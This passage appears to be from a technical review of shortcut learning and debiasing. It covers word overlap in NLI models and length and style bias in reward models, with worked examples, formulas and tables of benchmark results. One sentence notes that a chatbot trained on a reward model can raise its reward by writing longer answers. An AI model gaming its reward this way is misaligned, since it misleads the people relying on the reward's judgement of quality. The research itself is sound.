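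RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right but 93.6% of the natural ones. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "Probably". HANS scores may therefore overstate how much models depend on overlap.

Another possible reason is that the two sets differ in overlap. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, whereas many of the MNLI pairs probably have a word in the hypothesis that the premise lacks, and that word may reveal the label. Rajaee and colleagues found a similar gap within SNLI, where BERT did far worse on non-entailed pairs with complete overlap than on those with nearly complete overlap. A model that follows the overlap rule whenever overlap is complete could therefore still score high on natural pairs.

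### Balancing and removing the two kinds of feature

Joshi and colleagues created an irrelevant feature by adding "!!" to the end of the hypothesis in a quarter of MNLI examples and making 90% of those examples neutral. They then compared this feature with word overlap in two experiments on RoBERTa-large.

The first experiment tested what happens when a shortcut no longer predicts the label. It split the training data by whether the hypothesis ended in "!!", balanced the labels within each group, then trained a model on one group and tested it on both. Accuracy was about the same on the two groups. The same procedure was applied to high-overlap pairs (above 80%) and low-overlap pairs (below 20%), and a model trained on high overlap did badly on low overlap, especially on entailed pairs. Overlap did not predict the label in its training data, so a learned shortcut cannot explain this result.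 The two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may require knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

The second experiment removed each feature from the model's representation using iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the feature and deletes the direction the classifier uses. Removing "!!" had little effect on accuracy. Removing overlap took about 300 rounds on a representation of 1,024 numbers, and accuracy on non-entailed high-overlap pairs then fell sharply. Average accuracy on the development set also fell, but by less.

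This fits the idea that the model needs overlap information to do the task, but the removal method could also explain the result. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a classifier trained to detect one concept may also use features that belong to the main task, even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. Suppose gender is being removed from the representation of a model that predicts people's professions. If the gender classifier also relies slightly on profession features, deleting the direction it uses deletes some information about professions. Repeating this enough times can destroy all the information in the representation. In their experiments, the method damaged even classifiers that did not use the concept.

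Joshi and colleagues used data in which overlap was independent of the label, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it. Three hundred directions are also a large part of the representation. The accuracy drop is therefore only moderate evidence that overlap is necessary.

Removal also reduced accuracy in *UNMASK*, which used LEACE to erase the shortcut directions in a single step. LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points. On the entailed half of HANS, accuracy with LEACE was 72% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa, while every other method in the study stayed above 97%. Methods that don't use projection can cause similar losses. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, report that regularization against shortcuts can also suppress causal features.

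### Why overlap stays readable after debiasing

Joshi and colleagues explain the probing result by arguing that a model has to combine a necessary feature with others to handle it correctly. Word overlap with the premise, for example, cannot by itself distinguish "The actor paid the doctor" from "The doctor paid the actor." The combined feature still contains the original one, just as anyone who can recognize "not good" can tell that "not" is present. Debiasing pushes the model to learn more of these combinations, so overlap remains easy to detect. An irrelevant feature is not part of any useful combination and should fade once it stops predicting the label.

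The first experiment used an artificial task with sequences of ten symbols. In one version, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols were identical, so the presence of the symbol "2" was an irrelevant cue. In the other, a "2" reversed the label, so the cue was necessary. Small networks were trained on data that varied in how strongly "2" correlated with the label. As the correlation weakened, the irrelevant cue became harder to read from the networks' representations, while the necessary cue stayed easy to read even at zero correlation.

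The results for RoBERTa-large on MNLI are less clear-cut. The table gives compression scores. Group DRO is a training method that focuses on the group of examples with the highest current loss.

| Training | Overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subsample | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
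| Group DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

As the explanation predicts, probes could read overlap and negation at least as well as before. "!!" became much harder to read with balanced data and group DRO, slightly harder with product of experts, and no harder with debiased focal loss. The last two are the losses most often used for debiasing in NLI, and with them the contrast between the two kinds of feature is weak.

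The overlap scores could also come from a model that has merely learned to answer "non-entailment" more often when overlap is high, since it too has to detect the overlap. Debiased focal loss may produce this kind of shift, judging by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' separate scores on the two halves of HANS. A probe for overlap would score well whether the model uses syntax better or overcorrects, so high compression is not enough to tell the two apart.

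Larger models also encode features that they have stopped relying on. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, penalized models of up to 32 billion parameters during training for basing their outputs on an unwanted concept. The models then relied on the concept less, but newly trained linear probes could still detect it in most settings. Fel and colleagues consider it acceptable for a reward model to represent that an answer agrees with the user, as long as the model does not prefer the answer for that reason.

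## Why removing a shortcut can lower accuracy on matched data

A debiased model can lose accuracy on matched data for two main reasons. The shortcut may have carried information about the label that the model cannot get from the rest of the example, or the debiasing method may have weakened training on examples that also help the model learn the task itself. A better method can avoid the second loss but not the first, because a model that ignores the shortcut cannot use the information it carried.

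### Lost information

In a hypothetical task with two equally common labels, half of the items have clear content, and a model that reads it well is right 95% of the time. The other half have unclear content, and the same model is right 60% of the time. A shortcut points to the right label 70% of the time in both halves, independently of what the content suggests.

The most accurate predictor follows the more reliable source on each item, so it uses the content on clear items and the shortcut on unclear ones.

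| Predictor | Where the shortcut is right | Where the shortcut is wrong | Matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and shortcut | 97.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 |
| Content alone | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

Dropping the shortcut raises accuracy by 30 points on a challenge set where the shortcut is always wrong and lowers it by 5 points on matched data. Better training would not recover the 5 points, because the second predictor already uses the content as well as possible. The size of the loss depends on how uncertain the answer is from content alone. If the model could get 70% or more of the unclear items right from content alone, following the shortcut on those items would not improve accuracy on matched data, so dropping it would not lower accuracy.

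*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) illustrates this with a standard image task, telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The task's designers flipped a quarter of the labels, so the shape of the digit gives the right answer only 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits red or green in a way that predicts the label better than shape does, but the link between colour and label changes from one dataset to the next. A classifier that uses shape alone is reliable on all the datasets but rarely the best on any one of them. The paper proposes keeping colour and relearning how it relates to the label on each new dataset, using the shape classifier's guesses in place of labels. This requires unlabelled data from the new setting, and the proof assumes that shape and colour are independent given the label.

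### Lost training signal

Reweighting and product of experts shrink the gradient on examples that the bias-only model solves. Those examples also contain vocabulary, grammar and facts that the model needs for other examples. He et al. attribute the drop in matched accuracy partly to this smaller effective training set and partly to a loss that no longer optimizes for the training distribution. Clark et al. suggest that an ideal method would make the model solve such examples without the shortcut instead of ignoring them.

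An experiment by He and colleagues shows that debiasing can keep a model from fully learning legitimate features that are still in the data. They put a label word in front of every SNLI hypothesis. In training, the word was correct for a chosen share of examples and random for the rest. In the test set it was always random, so relying on it could not help. At a share of 90%, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy. Deleting exactly the examples whose labels the word gave away worked much better, but accuracy still fell at high shares because few examples remained. A product of experts with a hypothesis-only bias model did worse than this deletion because the bias model had also picked up legitimate features, which the main model then could not fully learn.

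The problem gets worse as the bias-only model gets stronger. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) tried using small but complete models, trained in advance and then frozen, as the bias-only model. The main models performed poorly, in some cases close to chance, probably because they avoided everything the small models had learned, including valid ways of doing the task.

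These two causes do not cover every case. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found that accuracy can fall even when the shortcut adds no information and every example keeps its full weight. Suppose the target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the shortcut is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. A linear model that fits this example with the smallest possible weights behaves as follows:

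- Without the shortcut, it puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$.
- With the shortcut, it puts a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$. Since $s$ contains $\alpha z_2$, the model now has an implicit weight of $\alpha$ on $z_2$.

The true weight on $z_2$ is 2, so for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 4 the model with the shortcut comes closer to it than the model without. It does so by luck, since $z_2$ never varied in training, and more varied data would remove the advantage. Khani and Liang prove that this effect can occur even when the labels are balanced against the shortcut. In their experiments, additional training on unlabelled data produced models that ignored the shortcut and had about the same average accuracy as models that used it.

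The same arithmetic could explain the shift to hidden shortcuts that Ravichander and colleagues observed. If the training example has two shortcuts, both equal to 1, the smallest weights that fit it are 2/3 on $z_1$ and 2/3 on each shortcut. Removing one shortcut raises the weight on the other to 1. Khani and Liang saw this in a model that predicts whether a celebrity in a photograph is wearing lipstick. Removing hair colour as a cue made the model more sensitive to earrings.

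### Which cause the reported losses point to

An experiment by Clark and colleagues can be used to roughly separate the two causes. They prefixed each MNLI hypothesis with a token that matched the label 80% of the time, then trained an older recurrent network on the modified data. They tested the network once with tokens that still matched the label 80% of the time and once with random tokens.

| Training | Accuracy, token informative | Accuracy, token random |
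|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5 | 69.4 |
| Reweighting | 82.7 | 75.4 |
| Product of experts | 81.3 | 76.3 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 77.7 | 76.8 |
| Ordinary, with random tokens in training | 78.9 | 78.9 |

The last row gives the accuracy of a network that never had a shortcut to learn and lost no training signal. It is about 7.6 points below 86.5%, and that gap is how much the information in the token adds to accuracy. Learned-mixin with the penalty made almost no use of the token and scored just over a point below the last row on the informative test, so most of its loss there came from losing that information. On random tokens, which carry no information to lose, it still scored about two points below the last row, which suggests that it also lost some training signal.

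Word overlap in MNLI is a much weaker shortcut than this token. Pairs with complete overlap are too rare to affect matched accuracy much. Partial overlap helps predict the label for more pairs, so removing it could account for some loss. But Utama and colleagues used the same bias-only model with two debiasing methods, and confidence regularization lost no accuracy on MNLI while product of experts lost 1.6 points. Most of the loss from product of experts therefore looks avoidable.

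Accuracy on matched data can fall because the model has lost the shortcut's information or because it never learned some examples. Accuracy alone cannot separate these causes, because it counts only the top answer. Confidence regularization usually leaves the same label on top, so a model trained this way may still use overlap to break ties on matched data. Utama and colleagues saw accuracy recover when they added the bias-only model back, but that does not separate the causes either, because this step both restores the shortcut's information and compensates for the examples the main model never learned.

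Results with different bias-only models are similarly ambiguous. He and colleagues used three, which on their own scored 52.5% (hypothesis only), 65.4% (overlap features) and 66.1% (word vectors without word order) on MNLI. Products of experts built on them lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.2, 2.8 and 2.4 points. A stronger bias-only model removes more training signal, but it also represents more information for BERT to give up, so either could explain the larger losses. Comparing methods is more useful. When He and colleagues deleted the examples that each bias-only model solved, instead of using a product, BERT lost between 19 and 33 points. The information to be given up was the same, so the extra loss came from the training, partly from lost signal and partly from an opposite shortcut that BERT learned from the remaining examples.

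On Quora question pairs, lost information probably plays a larger part. Utama and colleagues found that overlap features alone solve almost 80% of the training examples, and even confidence regularization lowered accuracy there. The cause of the accuracy loss therefore depends on the shortcut. The MNLI losses from overlap debiasing seem to come mainly from lost signal, but removing a shortcut as strong as the planted token or the overlap in Quora's data lowers accuracy under any method.

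### How the mix of examples changes the result

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If a share $s$ of a test set is bias-aligned, and a model's accuracy is $A_+$ on those examples and $A_-$ on the bias-conflicting ones, then

$$A = s\,A_+ + (1-s)\,A_-, \qquad \Delta A = s\,\Delta A_+ + (1-s)\,\Delta A_-.$$

Debiasing usually lowers accuracy on aligned examples ($A_+$) and raises it on conflicting ones ($A_-$). If $s$ is the share of aligned examples, overall accuracy stays level only if $A_-$ rises by $s/(1-s)$ points for every point $A_+$ falls.

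In the worked example, removing the shortcut lowers accuracy by 20 points on aligned items and raises it by 30 points on conflicting ones. Overall accuracy therefore falls by 5 points on matched data, where 70% of items are aligned, but rises by 5 points on a test with equal numbers of each. It would not change on a test where 60% of items are aligned.

For length in reward models, a realistic share of aligned pairs, where the longer answer is better, is 58% (the section on training methods gives the source). To keep overall accuracy unchanged, each point lost on these pairs requires a gain of $0.58/0.42 \approx 1.38$ points on the others. If debiasing lowers a reward model's accuracy by 10 points on aligned pairs and raises it by 12 on conflicting ones, its accuracy falls by about 0.8 points on held-out preferences but rises by 1 point on a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind. Two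 developers could therefore honestly report opposite effects for the same model, depending on which test set they used. Pairs of equal length, or the Normal comparisons in RM-Bench, add a third term to the average but do not change the argument.

The same trade-off occurs in larger and newer models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two vision-language models, with 7 billion and 11 billion parameters, on data in which between 0% and 100% of the examples had spurious correlations. As that proportion rose, both models improved on new kinds of spurious correlation and got worse on examples without one. Whether overall accuracy rises or falls depends on how many of each kind of example the test contains.

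### The dispute over what counts as spurious

So far, "shortcut" has meant a feature that someone chose to remove. Researchers disagree about which features should be removed, and their definitions of a shortcut have different consequences for accuracy.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the broadest view of spurious correlations in *Competency Problems*, counting any correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. They argue that in a language-understanding task no single feature should carry any information about the label, so with two labels $p(y \mid x_i)$ should be 0.5 for every feature $x_i$. The word "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a writer can negate it or use it sarcastically, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

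They trace such correlations to the way people create data. Imagine an annotator who draws examples from an unbiased source but discards a fraction $r$ of those in which "amazing" appears with a negative label. Among the examples with this word, positive and negative ones then remain in the ratio $1 : (1-r)$, which gives

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With $r = 0.2$, the share is about 56%. Collecting more data the same way doesn't change the share, but it makes the correlation easier to detect. Models learn weak correlations of this kind. Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI model single-word inputs and compared the 50 words most strongly tied to each label with the 50 least tied to it. The model's probability for the label was 8 to 15 points higher for the first group. They acknowledge that single-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model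 treats the same words in a sentence.

The definition is probably too broad. In their analysis of which word a prepositional phrase modifies, the combination of "have" and "of" almost determines the answer, and they exempt it because English grammar works that way. They also accept that "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately, and object to it only as a test of linguistic competence. Their argument therefore gives no reason to expect that removing such features will leave accuracy on matched data unchanged.

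*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to separate correlation from causal effect. In one version, reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so $p(\text{positive} \mid \text{pizza}) = (1+\alpha)/2$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference. At $\alpha = 0.4$, 70% of reviews that mention pizza are positive, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given sentence doesn't change its sentiment. In another version, writers express each sentiment half the time with a plain verb ("was great") and half the time with a negated one ("wasn't disappointing"). Neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the label, but changing either one reverses it. A feature's correlation with the label therefore doesn't show whether the feature affects it.

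This is a sound objection to treating all correlations alike, since Gardner and colleagues' rule would flag "delicious" along with "pizza". Eisenstein's alternative is harder to apply. He knows what affects the label in his grammar because he wrote it, but he concludes that for real text, someone has to supply that knowledge from an understanding of the task. He also notes that neither criterion explains why researchers treat negation as a shortcut and adjectives as legitimate evidence, since both play the same role in his model.

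In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) question whether removing correlations from data is possible or desirable. Suppose a training set has four examples, with "very good" and "not bad" labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labeled negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the data pass Gardner and colleagues' test. A model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and get "not very good" wrong. If each word pair also had to appear equally often with both labels, nothing in these examples would distinguish positive from negative. The proof covers only these two extremes, balancing single words and balancing everything. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that partial balancing can improve generalization, and they leave open whether an intermediate amount would remove the harmful correlations and keep the useful ones.

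Their second argument, which bears more directly on accuracy, is that readers constantly fall back on defaults when a text leaves something out, such as the assumption that a person who receives a gift is happy. A model without such defaults does worse when the context is missing. This is the same loss of information as in the worked example, where the shortcut is the default for unclear items. Defaults can also produce false certainty. A RoBERTa-large sentiment model gave a 99.99% probability of "positive" to a sentence saying only that, to the writer's "great surprise", a film differed from what they had expected. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest letting models abstain in such cases, though an ordinary accuracy score would count each abstention as an error. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where they think a model should have no default, even a statistically accurate one.

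Length in reward models is hard to classify under these definitions. Gardner and colleagues would call it spurious because it is a single feature that predicts the label. Eisenstein's test gives a mixed result, because padding an answer adds no quality but deleting a necessary step reduces it. Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument would allow a preference for the longer answer when nothing else separates the two, unless developers judge that default harmful enough to exclude. Many do, because a chatbot trained on the reward can raise its reward by writing more. Under all of these definitions, length still helps predict which answer an annotator chose, so removing it can lower held-out accuracy.

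### When product of experts recovers the intended predictor

The formula that Clark and colleagues use to justify product of experts follows in three steps, where $x^b$ again stands for an example's shortcut features, $x^{-b}$ for the rest and $c$ for the label:

$$\begin{aligned}
p(c \mid x^b, x^{-b}) &\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^b \mid c, x^{-b}) && \text{(Bayes' rule)}\\
&= p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^b \mid c) && \text{(conditional independence)}\\
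&\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\;\frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)} && \text{(Bayes' rule again)}
\end{aligned}$$

The second line assumes that once the label is known, the rest of the example reveals nothing more about the shortcut. Training pushes the product of the two models towards the true probabilities on the left. If the labels are equally common and the bias-only model is accurate, the main model must therefore converge, given enough data, to

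$$m(c \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c \mid x^b)},$$

which under the assumption equals $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, the intended predictor.

The worked example satisfies the assumption. In an unclear item, the content favours label A at 60 to 40 and the shortcut favours label B at 70 to 30. The combined odds for A are $1.5 \times \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.64$, so the best prediction from both sources is B. Dividing by the shortcut's odds of $\tfrac{3}{7}$ recovers the content's odds of 1.5, so the main model alone assigns A the correct 60% based on content.

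Now change one detail. Among the unclear items, the shortcut is right 90% of the time on one half and 50% on the other, and the content reveals which half an item belongs to. The bias-only model cannot see the content, so it reports 70% for all of them. Two things go wrong:

- **Overcorrection.** On an item where the shortcut is worthless, suppose that the content and the shortcut both point to A. The true odds are 1.5, from the content alone. The main model learns $1.5 \div \tfrac{7}{3} \approx 0.64$ and answers B, against its own reading of the content.
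- **Remaining bias.** On an item where the shortcut is 90% reliable, suppose that the content points to A and the shortcut to B. The true odds for A are $1.5 \div 9 \approx 0.17$. The main model learns $0.17 \div \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.39$ and still follows the shortcut.

Clark and colleagues produced the first of these errors in practice. In another version of their planted-token data, a second token showed whether the first was informative or random. When the first token was random, a product-of-experts model gave the label that token pointed to an average probability of 22.5%, although an unbiased model would give 33%. Learned-mixin, which can switch off the bias-only model for particular examples, gave 34.5%. Its accuracy on examples with a random first token was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for the product-of-experts model.

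The plain product does well when the assumption holds, even for shortcuts that reweighting barely corrects. In a third version, the planted token almost always named a wrong label, so it ruled out one of the three options. The bias-only model gave the true label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so reweighting gave nearly all examples similar weights. Reweighting raised accuracy on examples with random tokens only from 68.1% to 70.4%, while the product raised it to 77.3%.

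Word overlap violates the assumption because it provides a good deal of information about the rest of the pair even after the label is known. If a pair is not entailed and every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, the difference in meaning has to come from word order, sentence structure or a negation. Non-entailed pairs with little overlap can mention different things. Overlap is also partly necessary for judging entailment, as Joshi and colleagues argued, so a clean division into shortcut and content is doubtful.

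Length violates it too. Among preferred answers, the longer ones tend to contain more facts, examples and steps. The value of length also depends on the prompt, since extra detail may help in an explanation of a medical condition but is useless in an answer to "What is the capital of Peru?" Clark and colleagues (2020) point out that when both parts of a product contain the same information, the combination counts it twice, and training tends to push it out of one of them. If the length model already accounts for the value of detail, the main model may learn to undervalue it.

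More data of the same kind may not help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if the shortcut relates to the label in the same way in every training environment, it can be impossible to identify which part of the input would stay reliable elsewhere, even with unlimited data. A single preference dataset fits that description if its longer answers are usually also more detailed. Developers would need data in which length and detail vary separately, or an outside judgement about how much length should count.

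### Predictions for reward models

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference between their scores. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding log-odds, so conditional independence would make the reward a sum of a content score and a length score. The class prior $p(c)$ drops out because the order in which a dataset lists two answers is arbitrary. If conditional independence held, developers could remove length bias by subtracting the right function of length, without changing how the model judges content.

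Even this ideal correction should lower accuracy on held-out preferences, because annotators often disagree and the content of many pairs leaves doubt about which answer they chose. The loss is roughly limited, because if the longer answer wins 58% of the time regardless of content, length can help only on pairs where the content predicts the choice less than 58% of the time. If the content were useless on a quarter of the pairs, ignoring length would lower accuracy on those pairs from 58% to 50%, and overall accuracy by 2 points. Very large differences in length may predict the choice better than 58% of the time, which would make the loss larger.

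Removing the length shortcut should lower accuracy less on benchmarks, or even raise it. Wrong answers in benchmarks usually contain a definite error, so a capable reward model rarely needs length as a tiebreaker. Pairs where length favors the wrong answer are also often more common in benchmarks than in the training data. A weak reward model that cannot find the error is in the same position as the predictor on unclear items. It should lose more accuracy on pairs where the correct answer is longer, and its gains on the other pairs will come mostly from no longer being misled by length.

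A correction applied to a finished reward model can lose the information in length or overcorrect, but it cannot lose training signal because it doesn't change the training. Methods that reweight or discard preference pairs carry the same two risks and can also lose training signal. If a training method and a later correction reduce length bias equally, but the training method loses more held-out accuracy, lost training signal is a likely reason.

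Length and content are not independent, so a single length adjustment for all prompts is likely to be too strong in some domains and too weak in others. The risk of overcorrection is highest where good answers need to be long, as in code or step-by-step mathematics. It is also high for the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues found to do worse on padded correct solutions, because a length penalty would strengthen their existing bias.

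## Correcting a finished reward model for length and style

A developer can correct a reward model after training without changing its weights, either by adjusting its scores using only the length of each answer or by editing the model's internal activations while it scores an answer. Both methods take little compute and work on reward models that someone else trained. In published tests on RewardBench and RM-Bench, the stronger corrections mostly raise one kind of accuracy while lowering another.

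### The length penalty

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per character:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \alpha\,|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of characters in the answer and $\alpha$ is usually 0.001. An answer that is 500 characters longer than its rival loses half a point relative to it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this multiplies its odds of winning by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61.

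*RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes an early use of the penalty. Repeated rounds of training against a reward model had made a chatbot's answers much longer, so the developers tried penalizing length when they filtered the training data. Linear penalties are still in use. The final training run of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open language model, included one, but it applied only to over-length answers with a positive raw reward.

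The right value of $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the rewards, which varies between models. In RM-Bench's Schrödinger's cat example, the wrong answer is about 57 characters longer than the correct one and scores 0.18 higher. The usual penalty reduces that lead by 0.06, so the wrong answer still scores higher. Ranking the correct answer first would take an $\alpha$ above 0.003.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, found more extreme cases. The reward model Eurus-RM-7b gives rewards from about −1,000 to 1,000, so the penalty left its correlation between length and reward at 0.31. OffsetBias had almost no length bias before the penalty, which moved its correlation from −0.04 to −0.30 and gave it a preference for short answers.

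### Locally weighted regression

Huang and colleagues proposed estimating the length bias from the rewards themselves. They treat each reward as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They also assume that the true difference in quality between two answers averages zero, whatever their lengths. If long answers get higher rewards on average, the whole difference then counts as bias. The procedure is as follows:

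1. Score a large batch of answers and record their lengths.
2. For each answer, find the share of the batch that is closest to it in length. Give each of these neighbours a weight of $\big(1-(d/D)^3\big)^3$, where $d$ is its distance in length and $D$ is the distance to the farthest neighbour.
3. Fit a straight line to the neighbours' rewards and read its value at the answer's own length. This is the expected reward, $\hat r(|y|)$.
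4. Repeat the fit a few times, giving less weight to answers whose rewards are far from the line.
5. Use $r(x,y) - \hat r(|y|)$ as the corrected reward.

Nobody has to label which answers are better, and correcting 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

Suppose that answers of 500 characters average a reward of 1.0 and answers of 1,500 characters average 1.5. A short answer scores 1.6 and a long one 2.2. Regression subtracts the average for each length, which leaves 0.6 and 0.7, so the long answer still scores higher. The length penalty leaves 1.1 and 0.7, which reverses the order, because it takes 1.0 more from the long answer than from the short one, twice the observed bias of 0.5.

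Huang and colleagues applied both corrections to 33 reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. The penalty raised the score by 2.18 points on average, and regression raised it by 2.93. With regression, the largest gain was 9.01 points and the largest loss 1.03. Regression also reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.29 to 0.02, while the penalty reduced it only to 0.21.

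Their best-known figure, an average gain of 3.11 points, comes from applying the penalty and then the regression. In theory, applying the penalty first should have no effect, because a straight-line fit absorbs any linear penalty. The extra 0.18 points presumably come from an implementation detail.

Some of the gain comes from the make-up of RewardBench. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 60% on the benchmark and 90% on its Chat Hard section, which counts for a quarter of the score but has only 15% of the pairs. A reward model can therefore improve its score by favouring short answers. Huang and colleagues tested this by multiplying the estimated bias by a constant before subtracting it. A constant of 1 removes the correlation with length, but the average gain was highest at 1.4, a mild overcorrection that makes the corrected rewards favour shorter answers.

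Regression also works for other features that can be counted. Correcting for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases raised the average RewardBench score by 1.86 points. Correcting for these and length together raised it by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone did. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because their method does not account for the correlation between length and formatting.

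### Agreement with human votes

None of the studies of these corrections reports accuracy on held-out pairs from a reward model's own training data. The nearest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who used eight reward models to rank chatbots by their answers to 805 prompts. They compared these rankings with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Chatbot Arena also publishes a version that adjusts statistically for length.

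Regression improved all eight reward models' agreement with the length-adjusted ranking. Agreement with the unadjusted ranking improved for six and fell for two. For one of those two, BTRM-Qwen2, the rank correlation rose from 0.843 to 0.868 with the adjusted ranking and fell from 0.868 to 0.822 with the unadjusted ranking. The change was more favourable with the adjusted ranking for all eight models, as expected if voters partly prefer long answers. The penalty did much worse on the other model whose agreement fell, InternLM2-7B, lowering its correlation with the unadjusted ranking from 0.905 to 0.641.

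These correlations provide little information about individual pairs, because each chatbot's position is an average over hundreds of prompts. But they support the prediction that removing length bias can reduce agreement with people's actual choices.

### Editing neurons

Shinoda and colleagues wanted to correct several biases at once and to do so inside the model. Their method edits neurons, the individual numbers that a network's layers compute:

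1. Run the reward model on 500 RewardBench items. Record every neuron's activation at the last token, and measure the five features they study: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the prompt.
2. For each feature, select the $k$ neurons with the highest rank correlation with it and the $k$ with the lowest.
3. When scoring new answers, replace the activations of these neurons with their medians over the 500 items.

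They chose $k$ separately for each feature from seven values between 50 and 5,000, by trying 100 of the 16,807 possible combinations on the same 500 items.

The correction is meant to compare two answers as if they had the same length and style. It replaces the selected neurons' activations $m$ with their medians $m^*$, so the comparison changes from $r(y_1, m(y_1)) - r(y_2, m(y_2))$ to $r(y_1, m^*) - r(y_2, m^*)$. For this to remove only the bias, the bias has to affect the score through the selected neurons, and information about quality has to affect it some other way. A correlation between the neurons' activity and length does not establish either condition, because the same neurons may also respond to detail and the rest of the network may still detect length.

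Shinoda and colleagues tested two small reward models, FsfairX (based on Llama 3) and GRM (2 billion parameters, based on Gemma 2). They compared neuron editing with the length penalty and with regression. The two length columns below split the RewardBench test pairs by whether the better answer is longer or shorter.

| Model and correction | Longer is better | Shorter is better | RewardBench total | RM-Bench Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench total |
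|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.14 | 77.93 | 86.68 | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| + length penalty | 93.45 | 85.12 | 89.67 | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 | 73.02 |
| + regression | 93.45 | 85.95 | 90.08 | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 | 71.28 |
| + neuron editing | 95.25 | 78.02 | 86.80 | 88.95 | 75.74 | 49.04 | 71.24 |
| GRM | 89.94 | 89.34 | 88.96 | 86.68 | 71.47 | 45.68 | 67.95 |
| + length penalty | 88.14 | 90.99 | 89.13 | 84.00 | 71.56 | 51.25 | 68.94 |
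| + regression | 90.62 | 88.35 | 88.71 | 69.52 | 70.20 | 66.96 | 68.89 |
| + neuron editing | 90.17 | 89.42 | 89.13 | 86.18 | 71.87 | 47.59 | 68.55 |

They describe the trade-off between the two kinds of pair as a common problem for debiasing methods, and cite *Mind the Trade-off*, the NLI paper by Utama and colleagues. The comparison is apt, but NLI researchers measure the loss of accuracy on matched data, while these columns show it on the bias-aligned pairs of a benchmark.

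### The penalty and regression on the two benchmarks

Both corrections improve FsfairX's overall accuracy on RewardBench. The published percentages fit 885 pairs in which the longer answer is better and 1,210 in which the shorter one is. Based on those counts, the penalty makes FsfairX get 15 fewer pairs right when the longer answer is better and 87 more when the shorter one is. With regression, it gets 15 fewer and 97 more. FsfairX had a clear bias toward longer answers, and the benchmark contains more pairs where that bias hurt than where it helped.

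GRM was almost equally accurate on the two kinds of pair, so it had less room to improve. With the penalty, it lost 16 correct pairs and gained 20. Regression instead shifted it towards longer answers and slightly lowered its overall accuracy.

On RM-Bench, regression moved GRM strongly towards shorter and plainer answers. The method estimates the bias from each batch, so the same reward model can get opposite corrections on different data. After the correction, GRM's Easy, Normal and Hard scores were within about three points of each other, as they would be for a model that ignores style, and its total score rose by about one point.

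Regression overcorrected FsfairX. Easy accuracy fell from 88.43% to 59.64%, and Hard accuracy rose from 49.82% to 80.07%. Hard accuracy is now about 20 points above Easy accuracy, so the corrected model must favour the shorter or plainer answer. Total accuracy, at 71.28%, is almost unchanged, so it does not show that the bias has reversed.

One possible cause is that regression pools answers to different prompts. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the difference in reward between answers to the same prompt, so average rewards can vary between prompts for reasons unrelated to length. In Liu and colleagues' RM-Bench data, concise correct answers average 25 tokens in the safety domain and 503 in code. If a reward model scores code higher overall, regression will attribute the difference to length and subtract too much.

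The penalty raised FsfairX's Normal accuracy by 1.4 points, but this gain may come from favoring shorter answers rather than from judging content better. Normal comparisons match the two answers in style but only roughly in length. In the chat domain, detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and detailed correct ones 351, so a preference for short answers helps there too.

### Other features in the RewardBench results

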